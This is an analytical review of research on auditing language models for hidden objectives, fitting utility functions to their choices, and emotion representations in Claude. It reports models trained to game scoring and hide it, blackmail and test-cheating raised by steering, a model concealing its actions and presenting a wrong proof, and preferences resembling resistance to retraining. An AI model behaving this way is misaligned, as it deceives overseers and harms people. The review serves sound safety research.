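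*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model with a range of auditing tools, and three of them found it. The researchers could check the teams' answers because they knew what they had trained the model to do, whereas nobody could check a psychologist's reading of the man at dinner in this way.

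Four teams and one model are too few to show which methods work, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours and replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. One model, for example, gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

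With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. That tool used a second AI model to write many pieces of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where the target was more likely to reveal what it had learned. Tools for examining the target's internal activity helped in some cases, but none did as well overall as the best prompting tools.

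One tool altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, and success fell to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often falsely reported misbehaviour, and the investigator followed these false leads. Someone who didn't already know the right answers might have mistaken the reports for real findings.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had been trained more strongly to conceal it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even these models may be easier to audit than one that picked up a bad objective gradually in ordinary training.

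The answer sheet lists what the researchers trained each model to do. They describe one of the 14 behaviours as secretly wanting users to become attached to the model, but they checked that the training had worked by measuring how the model behaved in conversation. An investigator who names this behaviour wins the game even if nothing inside the model represents a user's attachment as a goal.

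## Utility functions fitted to language models

Developers don't deliberately give an ordinary language model a hidden objective, so researchers have no known objective to check their findings against. They can still ask the model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether one utility function fits its answers. Mazeika and colleagues did this with 23 models and concluded that "value systems have already emerged in AIs". The models' choices are orderly enough to support part of that conclusion. Later experiments tested whether utilities measured this way predict what models do in other situations, with much less favourable results.

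### From choices to bell curves

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. In each question, they described two outcomes to a model, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They couldn't ask about all 124,750 possible pairs, so after each round a program picked further pairs that seemed close in utility and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They presented the outcomes in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

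A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, which a fixed number for each outcome can't explain. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treat each outcome's utility as a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model chooses as if it drew one utility from each curve and took the outcome with the higher draw. The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is then

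Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Suppose that a fall in world poverty has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the discovery of a new species has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The formula gives

Φ((1.0 − 0.2) / √(0.36 + 0.64)) = Φ(0.8) ≈ 0.79,

so the model should choose the fall in poverty about 79 per cent of the time. If a kayak has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the model should choose the new species over the kayak 73 per cent of the time, and the fall in poverty over the kayak 93 per cent of the time. Once an observer has fitted the curves, she can predict the answer to a question that nobody has asked.

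Mazeika and colleagues tested such predictions on choices they had left out of the fitting, and found that accuracy rose steadily with model size. The predictions could have failed, because the formula always gives the higher probability to the outcome with the higher mean and so can't reproduce a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if every choice were a coin toss.

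Larger models also treated gambles more consistently. The utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. This was true even when the question stated no probabilities and the model had to estimate them, such as the chance of a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028.

These results show that the largest models rank descriptions of outcomes consistently, but not that the models care about the outcomes. A program that ranked sentences by how pleasant they sounded would also avoid cycles, and the representation theorem applies regardless of where the ranking comes from.

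As further evidence, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the bell curves did. As with the monkeys' dopamine neurons, this match shows that the activity contains the information. To show that the model uses it, someone would have to alter the activity and see whether the choices changed.

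### Ten American lives

The most widely discussed results are about how models value different people. Mazeika and colleagues asked about varying numbers of lives from different countries and fitted the curve

utility of *N* lives = *a* ln *N* + *b*

for each country. Suppose that *a* is 0.5 for both Japan and the United States, and that *b* is higher for Japan by 1.15. One Japanese life then has the same utility as *N* American lives when 0.5 × ln *N* = 1.15, which makes *N* about 10. That is roughly the rate they report for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They also report that GPT-4o would exchange about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. According to them, the same model may deny preferring one country's people if someone asks it directly.

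These rates depend heavily on how fast utility rises with the number of lives. If *a* were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same difference of 1.15 between the countries would give a rate of 100 to 1. The curve also implies that saving ten lives instead of one matters as much as saving 1,000 instead of 100. This may describe well how a model reacts to numbers in a sentence, but it would be a strange way to value lives.

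In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models and found similarly loaded rankings. In five of the seven, saving one Christian ranked last among the outcomes involving religions. The highest-ranked nationalities were mostly from poor countries, such as Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, while Russia, Saudi Arabia and Norway often ranked near the bottom. This may be because the models favour people they associate with need, though that wouldn't explain the result for Christians. Two of the models also ranked saving one artificial intelligence in their bottom three among the animals, close to saving a cockroach. GPT-4o, by contrast, valued the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people.

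### A test for "fitness maximization"

Mazeika and colleagues also asked whether models prefer outcomes in which AI systems like themselves spread. Each outcome described some form of copying, and they scored it by multiplying the copies' similarity to the model by the increase in their number. This resembles the *rb* in Hamilton's rule. An outcome that produces ten copies with a similarity of 0.5 scores 5, while one that produces four copies with a similarity of 0.9 scores 3.6.

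They then correlated these scores with the model's utilities for the same outcomes. The correlations were moderate and exceeded 0.5 in some models. At a correlation of 0.5, the score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in utility. The correlation also doesn't show how much of anything else the model would give up for more copies, which is the comparison between *rb* and *c* in Hamilton's rule. And a model that described itself as honest and helpful might well choose a world with more honest and helpful systems without any interest in its own reproduction. Mazeika and colleagues call the test preliminary and suggest only that it may reveal a "latent interest" in spreading or preserving a model's values.

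The resemblance to biological fitness is also limited. The couple on the pill have their desires partly because their ancestors reproduced. But a language model could prefer similar copies even if that preference never helped any earlier model to be copied. To call the preference an adaptation, researchers would need evidence of how it arose, which a correlation among the model's answers doesn't provide.

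In a related test, larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that current models resist attempts to change them, although it sounds like resistance to retraining.

### Does the question create the preference?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that preferences measured in this way shift with the wording and format of the question. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts report in their literature review in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) that choices can also vary with the order of the options, the method of asking, the persona the model adopts and its reasoning settings.

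Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long passages of code. The fitted utilities remained strongly correlated across all these changes.

Mazeika and colleagues found that models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome came first. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It always chose the money when the sum was raised to $10,000 and the car when it was lowered to $1,000. They infer that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when the question doesn't offer that option. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as a 50 per cent preference for each outcome, and they found that this improved predictions in a wide range of models.

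The inference is plausible for the car. A bias towards the first option that affected only close choices would look the same, but averaging would sensibly correct for that too. The checks are less reassuring about the exchange rates. A correlation across many outcomes depends mostly on large differences, such as the one between a kayak and an asteroid impact, so it could stay high even if the order of two nationalities changed. The variations also still required the model to choose one of two options. A model that would call two lives equally valuable if allowed has to pick one, and any slight tendency towards either then affects the fitted utilities. The broad ranking could therefore be robust even if some of the most alarming details depend on the question format.

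### Will a model work harder for what it prefers?

Rats work harder for food when they are hungry, which is one reason to think they want it. Zhou and Ackerman looked for similar evidence in seven models. They first fitted utilities for four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest of the 28 accuracies, one for each model and kind of outcome, was 0.889. Some of these choices were easy to predict, because every model chose to save 1,000 members of a religion rather than one. But accuracy was still 0.921 for policies, which can't be ranked by counting lives.

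Zhou and Ackerman then had each model write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each model wrote pairs of texts from prompts that differed only in the promised outcome, with one outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome.

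If the preferences worked as incentives, texts written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. Per 100 comparisons, the text for the preferred outcome won about 24 times and the other text about 22 times.

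A result like this is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect, so Zhou and Ackerman made several other comparisons.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Share won by first, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Plain request for effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
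| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |
| Preferred outcome | Ordinary prompt used in the effort test | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |

When asked to make an effort, the models wrote better texts than they usually did, and the judges could tell. This rules out the explanation that the models were already doing their best for every outcome. Their texts became longer and used rarer words, and their essays had more developed arguments. None of these features reliably changed with the preferred outcomes.

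After removing outright refusals, Zhou and Ackerman found that the models wrote worse texts when success would fund something harmful, so the models had not ignored the sentence about the sponsor.

A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't make the preferred side more likely to win, and even a promise to save 1,000 people produced no better work than no promise. This suggests that the problem wasn't weak incentives. The result was the same when the models could reason before writing an essay, so a lack of time to consider the offer doesn't explain it either.

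Other explanations remain. The models might have taken the prompt's instruction to "focus solely on the essay topic" to mean that they should disregard the prize. They may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. The harmful outcomes did have an effect, which counts against both explanations, but not decisively, since a model might react to harmful words even in a story it doesn't believe. A preference also need not affect the quality of someone's work, as when a surgeon likes some patients more than others but operates equally carefully on all of them.

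Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to reject them, rather than taking them from each model's own ranking. The models might rank these outcomes far below a ban on abortion or a military draft, which were near the bottom of several rankings. In that case, utility might affect quality, but only at the extreme. Alternatively, training may have taught the models to give worse responses to anything harmful, regardless of which options they prefer when choosing between two.

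*When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?*, by Slama and colleagues (2026), had more mixed results. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advising someone where to donate is close to choosing between two outcomes, so it isn't surprising that the same ranking predicts both. Working harder is different because the model has to treat the outcome as a reason to do something else well.

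Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences found in this way are not necessarily a safety concern. This is reasonable for essay quality, but less reassuring when someone asks a model to allocate medicine or recommend a policy, because those tasks consist of choosing between outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models because of the cost.

### The costs behind a diagnosis

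Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave language models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose a condition, rule it out, or defer the decision. Two of the four problems used data on heart disease and diabetes, and the other two used models that clinicians had specified of fever and crying in children.

Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 20 per cent chance of heart disease. It assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 5 to a missed case and 0.5 to deferring. The average loss is then 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing the disease and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for ruling it out, so the model should defer. If the loss for deferring were 0.9, it should diagnose the disease.

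To infer from a model's decisions how heavily it weighs each kind of error, an observer also has to know the probabilities it assigns. A model may diagnose heart disease because it weighs missed cases heavily or just because it assigns the disease a high probability. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability in a separate prompt. They then assumed that the model was noisily rational and found the relative weights that made its decisions most probable.

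They also asked each model what costs it would use. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the recovered costs implied the decision the model made in 82.2 per cent of cases, while its stated costs did so in only 24.2 per cent. Guessing at random among the three decisions would match about a third of them. The figures were 73.1 and 41.2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, and 74.6 and 58.0 per cent for GPT-5 with more reasoning. For Llama 4 Scout they were much closer, at 61.3 and 54.8 per cent. Asking about a specific patient did little to improve the stated costs overall. All the models stated a higher cost for missed cases, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied.

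The comparison favours the recovered costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the decisions. Some of the models also deferred in almost every case, and a very low cost of deferring will fit that pattern whatever the reason for it. Even so, the stated costs describe the models' behaviour poorly. If a hospital wanted to know how a model weighed missed cases against false alarms, it would have to examine the model's decisions instead of relying on the costs it states.

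The recovered costs were not stable either. When Yamin and colleagues included the correct probability in the prompt, the models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. A utility function shouldn't change when an agent merely learns how likely a disease is. The researchers also predicted how much the correct probabilities would improve each model's decisions if its costs stayed the same. These predictions correlated weakly and negatively with the actual improvements (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers used costs recovered from the new decisions.

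The wording of the question may explain part of this. The prompt asked whether the model *could* make a decision, and Yamin and colleagues counted "no" as a choice to defer. A model might answer "no" because it was unsure, without weighing the drawbacks of delay, and "yes" once the prompt gave it the probability. The "cost of deferring" would then partly measure how the model understands "can".

When the prompt told the models which costs to use, the recovered costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. Sometimes they moved in the wrong direction.

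### Selfish or short-sighted?

Yamin and colleagues had to separate a model's costs from its beliefs. In a game with several rounds, an observer must also separate what a player wants from how well the player plans. Abels and colleagues estimate these last two together, using a public goods game, a game in which players pay to avoid a shared loss, and one in which they draw on a shared resource.

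In the public goods game, each player has ten tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives the partner 0.8. In a single round, a player loses 0.4 on each token she contributes, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing. A player who cares only about her own and her partner's earnings will contribute if she puts more than a third of the total weight on her partner's.

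With two rounds and a partner who copies her previous move, contributing a token in the first round also brings her 0.8 in the second. The selfish player now gains 0.4 overall by contributing, so she should do it if she thinks ahead. Contributing could therefore show generosity or foresight, and refusing could show selfishness or a failure to think ahead. An observer can distinguish these explanations by varying the number of rounds. In the last round, the generous player will still contribute and the selfish planner won't.

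The utility function that Abels and colleagues fit includes the player's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the gap between them, and an effect on the environment. Five more numbers describe how the player departs from maximising it: how closely choices follow the calculated values, how much the player discounts later rounds, how often it considers only the present round, how inclined it is to repeat its last move, and how often it chooses at random. The prompt includes the partner's rule, so the observer doesn't have to guess what the model expects the partner to do.

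The researchers tested three open models, each under 24 sets of instructions about what to value and once with no such instructions. They predicted new choices better when they estimated planning errors along with preferences than when they assumed perfect planning. Estimates from one game also helped predict choices in the others, but preferences estimated from a separate set of 15 choice tasks, ten established and five new, did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. A model told to care about the environment might therefore express that concern in a simple choice but act differently when protecting the environment reduces its earnings.

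This is a better test of a utility function than fitting one set of choices, because the same preferences have to work in games with different rules. It doesn't solve the general problem of separating planners from rewards. Abels and colleagues allow for some kinds of mistakes and exclude others. For example, the number that measures how closely choices follow values can't be negative, which rules out a player who reliably does the opposite of what she wants. This assumption is sensible, but the data don't establish it.

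### An as-if utility function

These studies mainly support the as-if utility function among the four readings, and only over a limited range. One function can summarise a large model's choices between pairs of described outcomes and predict its answers to new questions of the same kind. The function is much worse at predicting how hard the model will work. The utilities that fit a model's diagnoses can also change when the prompt includes a probability.

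The evidence for a represented goal is weaker. The linear probes show that a model's internal activity contains information about how it will rank an outcome. A represented goal must also steer the model towards outcomes it ranks highly, and Zhou and Ackerman found no such effect when they gave models a way to bring those outcomes about. The transfer between games better supports the idea that something stable guides behaviour, but in most of those tests the prompt had told the model what to value, so what carried over may have been that instruction.

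None of this shows that the rankings have a selected function. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, and suggest this is because developers train them on overlapping text. If so, a tendency to rank one nationality above another could be a by-product of learning to predict that text, just as the heart's thumping noise is a by-product of pumping blood.

The rankings also don't reveal a design objective, since there is no sign that OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to value ten Americans as much as one Japanese person. Developers can try to train a model to choose according to an objective. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent when it had to answer "A" or "B". In open questions, however, the retrained model named the option with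 the highest fitted utility only 30.0 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent before the training.

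## Emotion representations in language models

The probes that predicted language models' choices only read the models' internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also altered internal states that correspond to words for emotions, and measured how the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed. They concluded that the model has *functional emotions*, meaning that it sometimes behaves like a person in an emotional state and that an internal representation of the emotion drives the behaviour.

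### From stories to vectors

The researchers chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each, twelve on each of 100 topics. Each story had a character who felt the emotion, but the model was told not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through the character's actions, words and thoughts. They then fed the stories back to the model and recorded its *activations*, the list of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each *token* (a word or part of a word). For each emotion, they averaged the activations over all its stories, starting from the fiftieth token of each story, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The difference is that emotion's *vector*.

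Suppose a layer's activations had only two numbers. If they average (63, 70) over the stories about fear and (60, 74) over the stories about all the emotions, the "afraid" vector is (3, −4), which has length 5. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs. If activations typically have length 100, steering with the "afraid" vector at a strength of 0.05 adds a vector of length 5, so (60, 80) becomes (63, 76).

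A vector made from stories could pick up something other than emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore removed from each vector the main directions in which activations varied across emotionally neutral dialogues. They also checked that the vectors responded to matching passages in a large collection of other documents. In a more demanding test, they changed only the dose in a message from a user who reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the user sounded equally cheerful in both messages.

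### Blissful and hostile tasks

The experiment on preferences used both reading and steering. The researchers listed 64 activities, asked the model to choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The activation of the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity correlated with the activity's rating at 0.71, and the activation of the "hostile" vector correlated at −0.74. Each vector on its own therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings.

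The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another would win about 77 per cent of them with the "blissful" vector and 15 per cent with the "hostile" one. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effects of steering closely followed the original correlations (r = 0.85).

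So these states can change the model's choices. But the researchers added the vectors, at a strength of 0.5, to the words that described each activity. This may have changed how the model interpreted each activity rather than how much it valued it.

The link with pleasantness was also weaker in later models. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which vector activations on the tasks that models preferred correlated with arousal (the intensity of an emotion) at 0.35 to 0.43 and with valence (its pleasantness) at −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the vectors tracked engagement more than pleasure.

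### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one version of Anthropic's blackmail test, which includes emails about an executive's affair, the unsteered model used blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72 per cent, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66 per cent. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early snapshot of the model because the final version recognises the scenario as a test so readily that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

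The researchers found a similar pattern in seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they subtracted "desperate" at a strength of 0.1, and about 70 per cent when they added it. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, while subtracting them made it harsher.

These effects don't depend only on how pleasant the emotion is. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. A little anger increased it, but with a lot of anger the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. In the programming tasks, adding "desperate" could make the model cheat more while its written reasoning stayed composed and showed no sign of desperation.

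Steering experiments show what a state can do, but not how often the model enters that state without steering. For blackmail, there is some evidence of both. Across six versions of the scenario without steering, the "desperate" vector was more active in those that led to more blackmail.

### Whose emotion is it?

Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state that belongs to the assistant. The vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, when Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions for a while and may return to Claude's own at the end.

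The researchers found that the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. But it uses the same two sets of representations whether the speakers are a user and an assistant or characters called Person 1 and Person 2.

To search further for a lasting emotional state, the researchers trained a classifier on dialogues in which speakers sometimes hid their feelings or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of fifteen between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. The model might still track a mood without storing it continuously, by using the earlier text whenever the mood becomes relevant.

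In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) treats the shared representations as evidence against valence, even in a purely functional sense. An actor can keep track of how much pain his character is in without being in pain. In people, being in pain differs from attributing pain to someone, and the vectors seem to correspond to attribution. Williams also points out that none of the main studies tested whether a model acts to change its own internal state, as a person does when taking a painkiller for a headache.

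### Does a fixed network rule out emotion?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) set a different standard. They think an emotion has to interpret the situation and reorganise processing in response, as fear does when it narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. This is close to what Tooby and Cosmides mean by a mode of operation. Goldenberg and Gross do not require facial expressions, a racing heart or even conscious feeling.

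They think the study of Claude partly supports the first function. The Tylenol messages are a good example, because the model had to infer that a cheerful message described an overdose. But brain-imaging studies haven't found a stable signature for each human emotion, so a vector this consistent looks to them like a representation of the *concept* of fear. They may be right about what the vector is, but its consistency is weak evidence for it. The vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so it could be a component shared by patterns that otherwise differ greatly. A stronger reason is that people interpret situations in light of their own concerns. The overdose threatened the user rather than the model, and the same vector would probably respond to an overdose in a novel.

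On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross argue that each forward pass, the calculation that produces one token, is "computationally fixed in its structure". They say the model therefore doesn't narrow its attention, speed up or make lasting changes to how it weighs new information.

The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, carries out the same operations in the same order for every token. One of these operations is called *attention*, and it sets how much the model draws on each earlier token. The weights depend on the current activations. Suppose that one part of the network gives the earlier words "knife" and "curtain" a score of 1 each. It turns scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so each word gets half of the attention. If adding the "afraid" vector raises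 the score for "knife" to 3, its share becomes

e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88.

Attention has narrowed to the threat, but the network's structure has not changed. A frightened person's brain also keeps nearly all its wiring from one second to the next.

Models can also take more or less time to make a decision. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, but a model can write ten or ten thousand tokens of reasoning before it acts. Peiris reports that in Mythos Preview, adding vectors for negative emotions made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, while adding vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common.

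There is also some evidence of changes in several kinds of processing at once. Williams describes an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small model to find its way through mazes with good and bad tiles, and extracted a vector for each kind of tile. When they added the vector for bad tiles, the model kept interrupting and doubting itself on maths problems, became less confident in its answers to factual questions, and refused more requests. The vector had the same effects on a copy that had never seen the mazes, so the training had apparently used an existing state. However, the self-doubt was a malfunction that went round in loops, unlike fear, which helps a person respond to a predator.

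The fixed forward pass doesn't rule out reorganisation, but Goldenberg and Gross are right that nobody has yet produced the evidence they ask for. They want to see sustained changes in attention, in speed, and in the kind and likelihood of responses. They would accept such changes in a system made of any material, and they compare the case to a group facing a common threat, whose attention narrows and whose decisions speed up even though the fear is spread over many people.

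*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports that emotional words in users' messages received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other words. This doesn't show that the model was in an emotional state, since even a calm reader notices the word "murder". A better experiment would add the "afraid" vector for the first fifty tokens only, then measure whether the model still gives extra attention to threats five hundred tokens later. The effect could last that long because everything the model writes becomes part of its input.

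The experiment would also need a control, such as adding a vector for gardening at the same strength, because any change to the activations alters later processing. The control shouldn't have the same effect as the emotion vector. According to Peiris, a vector for the personality trait "perfectionist" had the same effect on Mythos Preview's behaviour as one for "paranoia". Some apparent effects of emotion may therefore not depend on emotion.

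### Other models and other readings

Other researchers have reproduced the arrangement of the vectors more thoroughly than the effects of steering. In Claude, the main difference among the 171 vectors correlated with how pleasant people find the emotions (r = 0.81), and the next correlated with their arousal (r = 0.66). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports the correlation with pleasantness in two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, at up to 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation with arousal depended on which model had written the stories, reaching 0.45 for stories by Gemma and 0.21 for stories by Apertus.

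Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction with 205,200 new stories on Gemma 2 27B, a *base* model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The correlation with pleasantness was 0.72. The correlation with arousal was 0.67, but only in the later layers and with the full list of emotions, so he doesn't count that result as replicated. He also found a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness in the fixed numbers that the network assigns to each token before processing any context, so much of the arrangement may come from the meanings of words. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected this, and treat the arrangement as a check on their method more than a discovery.

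Neither of these replications included steering. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour in models of every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, but also made Qwen models produce stray Chinese text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) steered text towards joy or anger. Three raters working blind agreed that the tone had changed as intended, but while the joyful text was fluent, the angry text became garbled profanity. When steering does this much damage, a change in behaviour may be due to the damage rather than the emotion.

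Peiris questions something more basic, namely what the vectors represent. In stories, desperate people are usually running out of options. A model might represent this shortage of options, and the "desperate" vector would pick it up because people describe such situations in emotional words.

In one episode, Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial version of the problem. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris thinks this pattern is better explained by the model tracking its situation than by something like emotions. I don't think the episode is much evidence either way, because people also feel relieved when they find a bad way out, and many have been pleased with a proof that was wrong.

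Peiris's proposed test would be more informative. In other episodes, Mythos Preview hid what it had done, and Anthropic's researchers found that internal features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. They didn't report the activity of the emotion vectors. If the vectors stayed flat while those features were active, something outside the vectors drives the concealment.

### What is the representation for?

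Training adjusts a network's connections to reduce the loss or increase the reward. An emotion vector therefore has a selected function if the connections that produce it are there because the vector helped do one of these things. Claude first went through *pretraining*, in which it learned to predict text written mostly by people, and then through *post-training*, in which it learned to act as an assistant. The vectors could have a selected function in only one of these stages.

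Emotion representations probably help a model predict human text during pretraining. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the anger can predict the letter better. Hollowell's results support this explanation, because his base model had similar vectors without any training as an assistant. However, the vectors could be a by-product of other representations that improve the predictions. A researcher could test this by deleting the emotion vectors from a base model and checking whether it gets worse at predicting novels and complaints but not tide tables. Deleting the same number of random directions would serve as a control.

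A second answer is that post-training kept the vectors because they helped the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues raise this possibility, and one of their examples fits it. When a user asks about an attached contract that isn't there, the "surprised" vector spikes as the model detects the missing attachment. That might help the assistant say that the contract is missing instead of making one up.

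Post-training also made the "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" vectors more active and the "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" vectors less active. The changes were similar on neutral and emotionally charged prompts (r = 0.90). But this shows only that post-training affected the vectors. If it rewarded blunter answers, the gloomier activations might be a side effect.

The third answer is that the vectors are left over from pretraining, and nothing in post-training pushed the model to lose them. Activations before and after post-training were strongly correlated, at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on charged ones. When a species no longer needs an organ, the organ tends to degenerate because selection doesn't remove the harmful mutations that build up. Training has no close equivalent, because a connection that doesn't affect the reward gets no consistent push in either direction and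 can stay as it was. The vectors' survival is therefore very weak evidence that they were useful to the assistant.

The steering results don't show which of these answers is right either, because a leftover can have large effects. For example, steering with the "desperate" vector increases blackmail, though presumably nobody rewarded the model for blackmail. Cheating on programming tests may be different. If cheating sometimes passed the tests used in post-training, training would have strengthened whatever led the model to cheat, and the "desperate" vector could have acquired a function that the developers never wanted.

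Steering can also make a model seem to rely on a state more than it does. Williams describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found that steering along a direction in a Gemma model controlled its choices between tasks, but removing the direction hardly changed its ordinary choices.

An experimenter could test the second answer against the third by taking a copy of the pretrained model, halving the strength of the connections through which the emotion vectors affect later layers, and giving this copy and an intact one the same post-training. If the connections regained their strength, and the damaged copy's rewards rose as they did so, their usefulness to the assistant would explain why they are there. If they stayed at half strength and the damaged copy earned as much reward as the intact one throughout, they would be left over from pretraining. If the damaged copy started out worse but caught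 up without repairing the connections, the vectors would be useful but replaceable.

This post-training would have to use only rewards, because further training to imitate human text could restore the connections for the first reason. The result might also differ between emotions, since a vector that helps the model prepare a kind reply to a grieving user is more likely to be there because it is useful than the "spiteful" vector is.

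None of the three answers would mean that the vectors serve a hidden utility function. If they help to predict text, they are explained by a loss that engineers wrote down, and a network can represent desperation without representing its own loss. If post-training kept them, the same is true of the reward. If they are a leftover, their effect on the reward doesn't explain why they are still there.

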